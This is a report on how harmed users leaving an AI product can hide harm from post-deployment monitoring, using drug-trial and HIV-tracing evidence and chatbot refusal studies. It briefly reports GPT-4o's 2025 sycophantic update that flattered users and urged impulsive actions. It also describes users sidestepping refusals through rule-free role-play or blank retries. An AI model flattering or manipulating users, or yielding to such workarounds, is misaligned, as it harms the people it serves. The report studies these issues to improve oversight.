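# Detecting harms from deployed AI when harmed users leave the data

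## What goes missing when a harmed user leaves?

Post-deployment monitoring means watching an AI system after its release to learn how people use it and what harm results. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that risk depends on how a system interacts with people and society and on the tools they combine it with, which tests before release cannot fully predict. The practice is still young. Drawing on three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reported on the field's gaps and open questions and noted repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

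Much of the monitoring of deployed AI relies on records that people create by using the product, so a person's records end when they leave. If harmed users leave sooner than others, the remaining records understate the harm, and in bad cases the recorded harm falls while the real harm grows. Statisticians call this problem informative censoring and know it from clinical trials, where some patients drop out before their outcomes are recorded.

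### What a provider records

Stein and colleagues sort the available information into three kinds: which businesses and industries build on a model, how people use the resulting applications, and what impacts and incidents follow. Different companies may hold different kinds. OpenAI develops the model behind ChatGPT, hosts it and runs the application, so it receives users' conversations directly. When someone practises a language in Duolingo Max, which runs on an OpenAI model, Duolingo receives the usage data. The company hosting the model also processes that data, but its customers expect privacy. If people run a downloadable model on their own hardware, nobody can easily collect usage data at scale.

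A chatbot company's most plentiful data are its usage records: conversation logs, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and complaints. Logs cover everyone who chats, but someone has to search them for signs of trouble, usually with an automated classifier. Complaints come only from users who make the effort to write them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) draws this contrast between individual reports and Clio, a tool for finding patterns across conversations with the chatbot Claude, and treats the two as complementary.

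OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company compared versions of a model on small groups of users, looking at their ratings, their preferences between answers shown side by side, and their usage patterns. None of these records what happened to the users afterwards. In April 2025 those signals favoured an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI began to withdraw within days because it flattered users, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users leaving played no part in OpenAI's explanation, which was that its tests lacked the right signals. But the case does show that ratings are a poor measure of harm, since a user can like an answer and later regret acting on it.

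The later events, which statisticians call outcomes, mostly happen away from the product. In medicine, a hospital may hold the records of these events while the chatbot company holds the conversation. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) treats monitoring real health outcomes as a long-term ideal and warns that data silos between organisations may limit it.

Rates are also usually calculated among people who still use the product. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. These figures measure signs of distress, whatever the cause, rather than harm caused by ChatGPT. They are reasonable for judging how many current users need help, but a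 person who quit the week before is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. OpenAI also cautioned that the estimates might change materially as its users' behaviour changed. The same post reported a 65% fall in the rate of responses that broke OpenAI's guidelines for conversations about mental health. That rate is calculated per response rather than per user, so a fall in it doesn't show how users fared.

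Published research data can be even narrower. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, its public dataset on how people use ChatGPT excludes deleted conversations, users who opted out of model training, and users who had closed their accounts or had them closed by OpenAI. The dataset is meant for economic research rather than safety monitoring, but anyone who searched it for harm would miss these conversations and users.

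### How a record ends

People may stop appearing in a provider's records because they lose interest, switch to a competitor, delete the account, become too ill to type, or die. Most of these look the same in the logs, where the messages simply stop. Some people disappear from the records while still using the product, for instance by moving their conversations into a temporary mode. Measuring harm depends on whether the provider can still learn the outcome, so here a *stayer* is a person whose outcomes the monitor still records, and a *leaver* is a person whose outcomes it has stopped recording, for whatever reason.

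Under their privacy rules, companies then delete some of the data that departing users leave behind. OpenAI deletes cleared chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them or must keep them for security or legal reasons, and it may hold temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets the same 30-day limit for conversations that Claude users delete. Anthropic keeps other material much longer: up to two years for conversations that its automated systems flag as breaking its usage policy, up to seven years for the scores those systems assign, and five years for anything a user attached to a rating or bug report.

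These privacy rules are reasonable, but they make harm harder to measure. The conversations kept longest are those that a classifier flagged or a user reported. If someone follows bad medical advice that no classifier noticed and deletes the chat on day 20, the conversation may be gone by day 50, and a study of harm within 90 days could not examine it. Returning users are a smaller problem. OpenAI lets a person who has fully deleted an account open another with the same email address after 30 days, and unless the company links the two accounts, a study would count that person as both a user who left and a new one.

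### Censoring and the three kinds of missing data

*Censoring* happens when a person's record ends before the outcome of interest is known. If a user's record stops on day 40 with no harm in it, the provider doesn't know whether the user was harmed in the next 50 days. If a user files a complaint about an injury and then quits, the record isn't censored, because it already includes the outcome.

Some outcomes are missing only because the data were counted too early. For example, a user who joined 30 days ago and is still active has no 90-day outcome yet. Researchers call this administrative censoring, and *How real is the random censorship model in medical studies?* (2017) distinguishes it from drop-out. When people join at haphazard times and the study closes on a fixed date, there is reason to think the cut-off is unrelated to how they fare. That reasoning doesn't apply to drop-out, and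 a statistical test can't show that drop-out is unrelated to how people fare, because the test would need the outcomes that are missing.

Whether the gap does damage depends on why it arose. Oodally, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints*, set out the standard classification, which dates from 1976, and its counterpart for censoring:

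- Data are *missing completely at random* when the gap is unrelated to anything about the person, as when a server fault wipes the records of an arbitrary tenth of a chatbot's users.
- Data are *missing at random* when, among people alike in their recorded traits, leaving is unrelated to harm, as when free users of a chatbot leave more often than subscribers but, within each plan, harmed and unharmed users leave equally often.
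- Data are *missing not at random* when leaving is related to harm even among people alike in their recorded traits, as when a chatbot persuades a user to stop taking a medicine and the user falls ill and never logs in again, while similar users carry on.

The term "missing at random" misleads many readers, because data that are missing at random can still give a wrong overall rate. Suppose a product has 5,000 free users, of whom 8% suffer harm, and 5,000 subscribers, of whom 2% do. The true rate is 5%. Half the free users and a tenth of the subscribers then leave, regardless of harm. Among those who stay, the provider finds 200 harms in 2,500 free users and 90 in 4,500 subscribers, or 4.1% overall. The rate within each plan is still right, so the provider can recover the 5% by weighting each plan by its original number of users. This correction fails if harmed users are more likely to leave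 than unharmed users on the same plan. *Exploring the validity of the complete case analysis for regression models* (2023) cautions that many existing methods require data that are missing at random.

*Informative censoring* is drop-out that is not at random, meaning that people who leave differ in harm from otherwise similar people who stay. A high or uneven drop-out rate alone does not establish it. Oodally and colleagues stress that two arms of a trial can lose patients at different rates without bias, so long as the patients who leave resemble those who stay. They discuss a breast-cancer trial in which 5.6% of patients on the drug left early, compared with 1.8% on placebo, which raised a suspicion of bias but did not prove it.

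Departures can also make harm look more common than it is. In one of their simulations, the healthier patients leave one arm of the trial, which makes that arm look worse than it is. Something similar could happen with a companion chatbot that harms users by making them dependent, because the dependent users would stay while contented ones left. If 5% of 10,000 users are harmed, and 20% of the harmed but half of the unharmed leave, the provider finds 400 harmed users among the 5,150 who stay, a rate of 7.8%.

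### A worked example

The *harm rate* is the share of people who suffer a defined harm within a fixed time, recorded or not, among everyone who started using the system. The *observed harm rate* is the number of recorded harms divided by the number of stayers.

In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people start using an AI system, and 5% of them, or 500 people, are harmed within 90 days. Before the provider can record the outcome, 70% of the harmed users and 20% of the unharmed users leave, which removes 350 harmed people and 1,900 unharmed people from the data. The provider counts 150 harmed people among the 7,750 who stayed and reports a harm rate of 1.9%. The rate among the 2,250 people who left is 15.6%, about eight times as high, but the provider doesn't record those harms.

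Then the provider ships an update that doubles the rate of harm, and 1,000 of the next 10,000 people who join are harmed. The experience is also worse, so 90% of the harmed users leave, while unharmed users leave at the same rate as before.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| New users | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmed within 90 days | 500 | 1,000 |
| **Harm rate** | **5%** | **10%** |
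| Harmed users who leave | 350 | 900 |
| Unharmed users who leave | 1,900 | 1,800 |
| Stayers | 7,750 | 7,300 |
| Harms recorded among stayers | 150 | 100 |
| **Observed harm rate** | **1.9%** | **1.4%** |
| Harm rate among leavers | 15.6% | 33.3% |

The harm rate on the dashboard falls by more than a quarter while the actual harm doubles. Dividing by everyone who joined would not fix this, because the numerator would still omit the unrecorded harms. The rate would fall from 1.5% to 1.0%.

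The arithmetic is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the number of harmed people for each unharmed one. The observed odds equal the true odds multiplied by a retention ratio:

observed odds = true odds × (share of the harmed who stay ÷ share of the unharmed who stay)

Before the update, the true odds of harm are 500 to 9,500, or 0.053, and the retention ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 0.375. Their product is 0.020, which matches the 150 recorded harms to 7,600 unharmed users who stayed. After the update, the true odds rise to 0.111, but the ratio drops to 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 0.125, and the product is 0.014. The product fell because the odds of harm only a little more than doubled, while the share of harmed users who stayed fell to a third of its earlier value. If about 86% of the harmed users had left after the update, the two changes would have cancelled and the dashboard would have stayed at 1.9%.

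The provider's count of departures does rise with harm, from 2,250 to 2,700, but a price increase could also raise it. If harm had stayed at 5% and a quarter of the unharmed users had left instead of a fifth, the total would have been 2,725.

The example assumes that harmed people leave far more often than others, which would need to be checked against data from real AI systems. The formula holds whether or not they do. If harmed and unharmed people leave at the same rate, the ratio is 1 and the observed harm rate is correct, however many people have left.

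### Three questions, three distortions

A provider or regulator may want to know how many people a system has harmed, whether harm is rising, or whether one group suffers more of it than another. When harmed users leave, the answers are affected differently, so a monitor that works for one question may fail for another.

The count of harmed people is the most easily distorted, because it shifts whenever harmed and unharmed people leave at different rates. A provider that applied its 1.9% to all 10,000 users in the example would estimate about 194 harmed people, when there were 500.

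Even when the provider undercounts harm, it can still detect a trend if the share of harmed people who leave stays constant. Had that share stayed at 70% after the update, the provider would have found 300 harms among 7,500 stayers. That rate of 4.0% is still far too low, but it is about double the earlier figure, so an alarm would have been correct. The trend becomes unreliable when the share who leave changes, which is likely when an update makes harm worse. Such a change can also cause a false alarm. Suppose harm stays at 5% and the provider opens a good support line, so that only 40% of the harmed leave. The provider then records 300 harms among 7,900 stayers, and the observed harm rate doubles to 3.8% that month, although nobody was worse off.

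Comparisons between groups go wrong when harmed users leave the groups at different rates. Suppose the original 10,000 users are split into two equal groups. In group A, 200 people are harmed and 100 of them leave. In group B, 300 are harmed and 250 leave, perhaps because they have less patience with a bad product or are less able to afford it. A fifth of the unharmed users leave each group. The totals match the first column of the table, but the observed harm rate is 2.5% in group A and 1.3% in group B. Group B's true harm rate is 50% higher than group A's, yet its observed rate is about half as high, so a provider that sends help to the group with the higher observed rate will choose the wrong group.

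Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated a related failure in automated decisions such as lending. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan, so a group that the model always rejects never enters the data that could correct the model. In one simulation, the rejected group made up 15% of the population. AUC measures how well a model ranks people, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the data that the lender would see, the model that rejected the group had an AUC of 0.811, slightly above the 0.795 of a model trained on representative data. On the whole population, its AUC was 0.660, compared with 0.756 for the model trained on representative data. The system turned these people down, while harmed users leave on their own, but in both cases performance looks good because the records lack the cases that would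 lower it.

A provider can compare groups only on traits it knows, and for chatbots it often knows few. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, the public statistics on personal use of ChatGPT, breaks usage down by the age users report and, because the company does not collect gender, by whether their first names are typically masculine or feminine. The breakdowns show each group's share of messages sent. If many people in one age group stopped using ChatGPT after a bad experience, that group's share would shrink, but it would shrink just as much if they left because they were bored.

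## How much harm has this hidden in medicine?

The worked example could show the harm among leavers because it is fictional. Measuring how large the gap gets in practice requires finding real leavers and establishing what happened to them. Medical researchers have done this several times, mostly by counting deaths, because a death is hard to mistake for anything else and relatives can report it.

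### Rofecoxib and the 14-day rule

Rofecoxib, which the drug company Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller for arthritis and other conditions. More than 80 million people took it between May 1999 and September 2004, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. Merck withdrew it after a trial called APPROVe linked it to heart attacks and strokes. By then, Merck had also tested it in older people to see whether it could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease, and the data from those trials contained an earlier warning of harm.

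The prevention trial enrolled 1,457 people with mild cognitive impairment and ran for up to four years. The treatment trial enrolled 692 people with Alzheimer's disease and lasted a year. In both, Merck assigned patients at random to rofecoxib or a placebo.

When a patient stops taking the drug, the trial's analysts have to decide whether to count what happens to that patient afterwards. An *intention-to-treat* analysis counts every death among the people assigned to the drug, including those who gave it up after a week. An *on-treatment* analysis counts only deaths that occur while people are taking the drug or shortly afterwards. In these trials, patients left the on-treatment data 14 days after their last dose.

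If a drug does harm only while people take it, on-treatment counting makes the harm easier to detect, because it leaves out later deaths that would obscure the difference between the groups. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) describes two situations in which this method misleads. The harm may continue after people stop taking the drug, or side effects may be the reason they stop. In the second situation, the patients still on the drug are the ones who tolerate it best, so they are no longer comparable with the placebo group.

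Patients on rofecoxib did stop sooner. Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), which the company prepared for advisers to the US drug regulator, gives 1,677 patient-years of treatment on rofecoxib and 1,891 on placebo, although the two groups were almost the same size. Deaths alone can't explain a difference that large. The same document contains the deaths before and after the 14-day limit:

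| Deaths in the two trials | Rofecoxib (1,069 patients) | Placebo (1,074 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| On treatment, or from an event that began within 14 days of the last dose | 36 | 19 |
| Later, prevention trial | 17 | 5 |
| Later, treatment trial | 4 | 2 |
| In a three-month withdrawal phase after the treatment trial | 0 | 3 |
| **All deaths** | **57** | **29** |

Psaty and Kronmal reached the same totals from the raw data. Their agreement is reassuring because Kronmal had been a paid expert witness for people suing Merck.

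Stopping the count at 14 days would miss 21 of the 57 deaths from all causes in the rofecoxib group, or 37%, but would barely change the comparison with placebo. On-treatment death rates were 2.1 per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 1.0 on placebo. Psaty and Kronmal's intention-to-treat analysis gave a hazard ratio (here, the ratio of the two groups' death rates) of 2.13. By either method, patients on rofecoxib died about twice as often as those on placebo.

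It did more damage to the evidence on the heart. While on treatment, 42 patients in the rofecoxib group and 48 in the placebo group had a confirmed thrombotic event, meaning a heart attack, stroke or other harm from a blood clot. After adjusting for the shorter time patients spent on rofecoxib, Merck calculated a relative risk of 1.01, or almost no difference. These events caused only 16 of the on-treatment deaths, 11 on rofecoxib and 5 on placebo, so few that chance could explain the difference.

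In *Under-reporting of cardiovascular events in the rofecoxib Alzheimer disease studies*, Avorn, Sigelman and colleagues (2012) reanalyzed the patient-level data, counting confirmed cardiovascular deaths by intention to treat and including a third Alzheimer's trial that Merck had ended early. Rofecoxib more than tripled the risk of these deaths (risk ratio 3.57, interval 1.48 to 9.72). The size of the effect is very uncertain, but even the low end of the interval is a substantial increase. They concluded that the increase was already statistically significant around the middle of 2001, nearly 40 months before Merck withdrew the drug.

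There is a fair objection to counting the late deaths, because Merck had off-drug records for fewer than half the patients in the prevention trial. It had records for 356 patients from the rofecoxib group, followed for a median of 29 weeks, and 307 from the placebo group, followed for a median of 20, so it had more opportunity to observe deaths among the rofecoxib patients. Also, 11 of the 17 late rofecoxib deaths came more than 48 weeks after treatment ended, when they are harder to attribute to the drug. The extra follow-up looks too small to account for 17 deaths in the rofecoxib group against 5 in the placebo group, but an intention-to-treat analysis that is missing many late records also has a censoring problem.

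### What Merck knew in 2001

In April 2001 one of Merck's own statisticians found the missing deaths by running an intention-to-treat analysis of the two trials, which showed 34 deaths on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 2.99. In July the company sent the FDA a report that gave 29 deaths on rofecoxib and 17 on placebo, and concluded that they did not point to a specific increased risk.

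Informative censoring explains only part of the difference between those two sets of figures. In the prevention trial, counted deaths fell from 21 to 15 for rofecoxib and stayed at 9 for placebo, as one would expect if the 14-day rule removed patients whom the drug had harmed. In the treatment trial, Merck instead extended the count by three months, which raised the placebo deaths from 3 to 8 but the rofecoxib deaths only from 13 to 14. Psaty and Kronmal complain that the July report did not clearly describe how the company arrived at its counts.

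Even the milder figures worried the FDA, which asked in December 2001 whether the prevention trial's safety monitoring board knew about the excess deaths in the treatment trial. Merck replied that the trial had no such board and that the differences were small and most consistent with chance. The trial continued for about two years, during which 20 more patients on rofecoxib and 12 more on placebo died. The FDA received the intention-to-treat data in 2003. The journal articles on the trials, published in 2004 and 2005, listed deaths without any statistical test and described the drug as well tolerated.

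The rofecoxib case combines a counting rule that hid deaths with a company that didn't promptly disclose the deaths it had found. Only the counting rule is a statistical problem. Merck had records for many of the patients who had stopped taking the drug, but an AI provider that loses contact with users who leave couldn't run the April analysis.

APPROVe, the trial that ended the drug's sales, began with the same 14-day rule. It enrolled 2,587 people with a history of bowel polyps. After ending treatment early, the researchers tried to follow everyone for at least another year and obtained cardiovascular records for 84% of participants and death records for 95%. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008) reports that 59 people on rofecoxib and 34 on placebo had a heart attack, a stroke or a death from cardiovascular, haemorrhagic or unknown causes, a hazard ratio of 1.79.

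The longer follow-up also provided evidence about when the risk began. Merck had told the FDA's advisers that the risk did not appear to be raised during the first 18 months of use. In the final analysis, the hazard ratio did not change substantially over time, and the researchers considered the data compatible with a risk that started early and lasted for a year after people stopped taking the drug. The increase in the year after stopping was not statistically significant on its own. The two analyses also counted somewhat different events, so the longer follow-up may not fully explain why their results differ.

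### HIV clinics that looked for their missing patients

HIV treatment lasts for life, and in many countries clinics can't look patients up in a national death register. When a patient stops coming, the clinic can't tell from the missed appointment whether they have died, moved to another clinic or given up treatment.

Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues (2018), in *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment among active patients*, studied 165,464 adults who visited 64 clinics in four provinces of Zambia over two years. The clinics had lost 28,111 of them (17%), meaning that these patients were more than 90 days late for an appointment. Health workers tried to trace a random sample of 2,892 lost patients. They searched clinic files, telephoned, and travelled by bicycle, motorcycle and public transport to look for them, making at least three attempts for each person. They learned whether 2,163 of them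 (75%) were alive. Of the lost patients, 17% had died.

The researchers then weighted the traced patients to represent all the lost ones. This raised estimated mortality within two years of starting treatment from 1.9% to 7.0% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 8.4%), and from 2.1% to 8.3% among people who had started treatment during the study. The clinics knew that about 1% of their patients, or some 1,650 people, had died. If 17% of all the lost patients had died, a rough calculation gives nearly 4,800 unrecorded deaths, almost three for each recorded one.

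Tracing also changed which province appeared to have the highest death rate among all patients, from Eastern Province in the clinics' own records to Western Province after the correction. The corrected rate was three times the recorded rate in Eastern Province and eight times in Lusaka Province, which contains the capital. Holmes and colleagues suggest that people in a large city may move more and have weaker ties to their clinic, so the clinic records fewer of their deaths.

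The weak point is that a quarter of the sample could not be found. These people were similar in age, sex and medical history to those who were found, but they may have died at a different rate. The share found also ranged from 54% to 93% across clinics.

An earlier, much smaller study in Botswana found an even higher death rate among the missing. *Overestimates of Survival after HAART* (Bisson, Gaolathe and colleagues, 2008) reports on 410 adults who began HIV treatment at one clinic in the capital, Gaborone, in 2003. The clinic knew of 29 deaths in the first year and had lost track of 68 other patients. After telephone calls and home visits, the researchers confirmed that 40 of the 68 had died. Another 6 were still being treated at the same clinic under different record numbers, and 22 remained missing. Tracing raised the number of known deaths from 29 to 69, which means the clinic had been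 unaware of 58% of them. It lowered estimated one-year survival from 92% to 83%.

In the worked example, the observed odds of harm equalled the true odds times a retention ratio, which can also be calculated for the Botswana clinic. Leaving aside the 22 people still missing, the clinic had recorded 29 of the 69 patients who died (42%) and 313 of the 319 who lived (98%). The retention ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.98, or 0.43, which isn't far from the 0.375 the example assumed before the update. The true ratio may have been lower, because the 22 missing patients had weaker immune systems at the start than those who stayed in care, and Bisson and colleagues suspected that some of the missing patients had died too.

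The missing deaths also obscured that being male was a risk factor. Before tracing, men appeared to die at 1.41 times the rate of women, but the interval of 0.65 to 3.05 was consistent with no difference. After tracing, the ratio was 1.74, and the interval of 1.05 to 2.87 excluded equality. Some of the added clarity came from having more deaths to analyse, which narrowed the interval.

The clinics in both countries had lost about 17% of their patients, but 59% of the lost patients in Botswana had died, compared with 17% in Zambia. The Botswana patients were sicker when they began treatment, and their clinic declared them lost after 30 days rather than the 90 used in Zambia.

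### When the leavers look healthier

Patients who drop out of the data don't always fare worse. *Correcting mortality estimates among children and youth on antiretroviral therapy* (Nyakato, Schomaker and colleagues, 2024) studied young people with HIV in southern Africa and used two methods to find those whom clinics had lost track of.

In Lesotho, Malawi, Mozambique, Zambia and Zimbabwe, tracers used text messages, calls and home visits to look for 680 patients aged up to 24 whom clinics had lost track of. They found out whether 462 were alive or dead. Of these, 62 (13.4%) had died, compared with 12.6% of patients whom the clinics had not lost. In South Africa's Western Cape, the researchers searched for 1,720 lost children in the province's electronic health records. They found 1,310, of whom 45 (3.4%) had died, compared with 9.4% of children whom the clinics had not lost.

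The second result depends heavily on what the province's records contain. A living child appears in them after any clinic visit, prescription, blood test or hospital stay in the province, but a death is recorded only if it happened in a health facility. Linking the records to the national population register might have revealed the other deaths, but few of the children had an identity number on file.

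Suppose clinics lose 1,000 children and 100 of them die, 20 in hospital and 80 at home. Of the 900 who live, 720 use another clinic in the province. If the children who died at home have no later records, a search of health records finds 740 children, 20 of them dead, and gives a death rate of 2.7% when the true rate is 10%. If 5% of the children who stayed had died, the children who left would seem to have a lower death rate, when their true rate was twice as high. A tracer who visits homes can hear about a death there from the family, but may not learn reliably whether a living child attends another clinic. In the study, 47% of the linked children were found to have moved to another clinic by themselves, compared with 21% of the traced patients.

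Poor detection of deaths may be only part of the explanation. Nyakato and colleagues note that children in the Western Cape may actually have died less often, because the province has better health care and less poverty than the other countries.

The way the study divided its patients also affects the comparison. Patients were not counted as lost if their clinic knew they had died, so all the recorded deaths are in the group that stayed. In one country the clinics had lost 85% of their young patients, and 64% of the remaining 742 were dead. That percentage is so high mainly because most of the living patients were counted as lost.

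The near tie of 13.4% and 12.6% averages over opposite results in different countries. In one country, the death rate was 14% for leavers and 8% for those who stayed. In the other four, leavers had the lower rate, although some of these figures are based on fewer than ten deaths. The leavers' rates here were calculated by dividing each country's deaths by the number of people found, because the study's column of deaths among traced patients adds up to 100% and so seems to give each country's share of the 62 deaths instead of a death rate.

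A low death rate among leavers also does not prove that the programme has overestimated mortality. Nyakato and colleagues compared six ways of estimating deaths within two years. The usual method, which censors lost patients at their last visit, gave the lowest estimate in both populations, 6.0% in the five countries and 4.0% in the Western Cape. It did so in the Western Cape even though the lost children there seemed to fare better. But a simple share of deaths ignores when people died and how long researchers followed them. About three-quarters of the lost children in the Western Cape had been on treatment for at least a year at their last visit, so they had already survived the most dangerous months. The researchers warn against applying a correction from one region, population or period to another.

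### From patients to users of software

In the adult HIV studies, the clinic in Botswana had recorded about two-fifths of the deaths that researchers eventually confirmed, and the recorded two-year mortality in Zambia was about a quarter of the corrected figure. These may be unusually bad cases, since researchers have most reason to trace patients where they already suspect that deaths are going unrecorded.

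Applying those proportions to a chatbot would be a mistake, because the reasons for leaving differ. Some patients disappeared because they had died. Among people new to treatment in Zambia, half of all deaths were of patients who had never missed a visit, so their absence was a result of their death. A chatbot user who dies would disappear from the data in the same way. But another 32% of those deaths came while the patient was more than 90 days overdue, and going without HIV drugs is dangerous, so some of the excess deaths among leavers may be a result of leaving. Someone who gives up a harmful chatbot is more likely to benefit from stopping, so this part of the gap may not exist for chatbots.

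Clinics also have advantages that a software company usually lacks. They expect patients on particular dates, so they can tell within weeks that someone is missing, and they often have a phone number and address. Chatbot users have no appointments, so their absence is harder to notice. The rofecoxib trials had a placebo group, which let researchers estimate how many deaths to expect without the drug. A company that traced its former users and found that some had died would need a similar comparison before it could attribute any of the deaths to its product.

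Most harms from software will not kill the user, so a harmed user can keep using the product. The medical studies don't show whether people who survive a harm are more likely to leave than anyone else.

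## Do people harmed by an AI system leave it?

In Botswana, researchers could calculate the retention ratio because they traced most of the missing patients. Research on AI users so far mostly measures events milder than death or injury, such as a refused request, and absences shorter than a closed account. It suggests that bad experiences drive some people away, but also gives reasons to expect that some harms keep people using the product.

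### What users do after a refusal

Refusals are a convenient way to test whether bad experiences make people stop using an AI system, because they often frustrate users and a program can find them in the logs. A refusal is usually not a harm, though, and it may prevent one.

Users whose requests a chatbot refuses are hard to compare with other users because the two groups differ. Someone who asks for something risky may only be testing the chatbot, and would have stopped soon anyway. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, gets around this by using the fact that a language model picks its words partly by chance, so it can refuse a request in one conversation and fulfil the same request in another. One request in the logs, for a story in which a film character hypnotises her cousin, appeared word for word in ten conversations with the same version of GPT-4. The model refused nine times and complied once.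 Chance largely decided which users were refused, much as in a randomised trial.

Few requests have an exact match, so the method also compares similar ones. One program labels whether the model's first reply is a refusal. Another converts the user's request into a list of numbers that represent its meaning, and a moderation tool scores how risky the request is. Statistical models then use these numbers to estimate how likely each request was to be refused and how likely the user was to continue. The result is an estimate of how much refusal changed the share of users who sent another message, among the conversations where the model refused.

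Kireyev applied this to 15 models in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Some models appear in more than one sample, which gives 19 combinations of model and data, and 13 of these had enough data for a precise estimate. A refusal lowered the share of users who wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of the 13 and had no clear effect in the other six. The largest drop was 17.4 points (interval 6.5 to 28.3), for the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

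The drops are larger in relative terms, because many users stop after one message whatever the reply. Kireyev's analysis of labelling errors implies that, in the seven combinations with a clear effect, users were 24% to 51% less likely to write again than if the model had answered. This gives a retention ratio between 0.49 and 0.76, a smaller drop than in the worked example, where the ratio is 0.375. These figures cover only the next message. Someone who gives up on one conversation may start another later, and Kireyev did not measure whether people closed their accounts.

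Users whose requests are refused can disappear from a provider's data more often than the refusals themselves would explain. Koala-13b users were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal than after an answer, but comparing similar requests reduced the difference to about 3 points, which chance could explain. Most of the gap came from the kind of request. Kireyev wanted to know what a company loses by refusing, so the smaller number is the right one there. But a provider that counts only the users who remain misses the others whether the refusal drove them off or they were leaving anyway. Unless it adjusts for what people asked, the whole 21-point gap distorts its figures.

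Users who stayed were not necessarily content. Among messages that followed a refusal and contained any text, 58% repeated or rephrased the refused request, and another 20% tried to get around the refusal, for example by asking the model to play a character without rules. In one sample, of GPT-3.5 users, refusals seemed to make people more likely to continue, by 8.2 points, although the interval ran from −5.9 to 22.2. Of the messages these users sent after a refusal, 41% were blank. A blank message makes the model try again, and in a spot check the model often then produced what it had just refused.

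The method assumes that nothing else about a request affects both the refusal and the user's next step. In six of the 13 combinations, a hidden difference would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result, but the other results are less secure. When Kireyev used a different program to label refusals, one of the seven clear effects, for Vicuna-13b, was no longer clear. The method also fails when refusals are too predictable. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky requests, which left too few comparable answers. A provider would face the same problem with any bad experience that nearly everyone in a group shares.

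The size of the effect also depends on the users. GPT-4o lost 7.6 points per refusal in a sample of general traffic but 2.9 points in a sample of riskier requests. Both samples come from free sites that attract enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev warns against applying the numbers to consumer products.

### Longer absences from a bank's chatbot

For evidence on people who stay away longer, Kireyev cites a study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term abandonments came after a single failed exchange. An exchange failed when the chatbot did not understand a message or mistook it for something else. *A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies* (Li, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) analysed conversations between 1,685 people and a Taiwanese bank's chatbot from May to July 2017. The chatbot, which belongs to an earlier generation of technology, answered general questions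 on topics such as exchange rates and credit cards, and people made nearly two-thirds of their inputs by pressing buttons.

The 45% is the share of departures that followed a first failure, not the chance that a user leaves after one. Only 14.9% of users abandoned the chatbot at their first failure, and 25.9% did so at a second failure in a row. First failures preceded so many departures partly because far more people experience one failure than three.

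Li and colleagues defined abandonment as an absence of more than ten days, because about four-fifths of the users who came back did so within that time. Among people who had been away that long before the end of June, 94.5% did not return before the data ended, so the definition seems reasonable, although the researchers stress that they could not see what happened after July. A bigger problem is that satisfied people leave too. A customer who finds the exchange rate they wanted may not need to return for months. To show that failures drive people away, researchers would have to compare how often people leave after a failed interaction with how often they leave after a successful one.

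The study also suggests how a product ends up with tolerant users. The chance of abandoning the chatbot dropped sharply after four failures in a row, and Li and colleagues think people who had stayed through that many were more willing to keep trying. If so, a provider that looked only at its most persistent users would conclude that failures have little effect.

### When a badly served group shrinks

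If poor service does drive people away, the damage can spread beyond the measurements, because companies also train new models on data from the people who remain. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this feedback. A speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with a minority accent may lose speakers with that accent, and the next version then learns from fewer of them. For each group, the number of users in the next round is

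λ(t+1) = λ(t) × ν(R) + b

where λ(t) is the number of users now, R is the error rate the group experiences, ν(R) is the share who stay, and b is the number of new users. The share who stay falls as the error rate rises.

If users leave more often when a system makes more errors for them, the average error rate among current users can be lower than the average among people who join. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups join every month, and the share of each group's users who leave each month equals the group's error rate. A group with a 5% error rate settles at 20,000 users, because 5% of 20,000 is 1,000, so departures match arrivals. A group with a 20% error rate settles at 5,000. The average error rate is then 8% among current users, compared with 12.5% among people who join.

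Now suppose the company retrains its model on current users, most of whom belong to the first group. That group's error rate falls to 4% and the second group's rises to 25%, so the groups settle at 25,000 and 4,000 users. The average error rate among current users falls to 6.9%, while the average among people who join rises to 14.5%. This happens even if the company records every error its current users experience.

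In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups each started with 1,000 new users per round. The model sorted their queries into two classes with a single straight line. One line worked well for both groups, but the line that was best for one group was right only half the time for the other. Accuracy was high and similar for both groups at first. Then chance differences made one group slightly smaller, so the next model fit the larger group better, which made the smaller one shrink further. After about 300 rounds, the smaller group's accuracy collapsed on most runs, and by round 500 the group had almost vanished from the data. A different training method, which gives extra weight to the queries with the largest errors, kept accuracy at about 80% without needing to know who belonged to which group.

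The researchers also ran an experiment in which people used software that suggests the next word as they type. They built ten versions from different mixtures of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each copied ten tweets in one of the two dialects and then said whether they would keep using the system, giving 1,000 responses in total. For African-American English, the training method that emphasised large errors raised the estimated share who would stay from 70% to 85%, and median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5.

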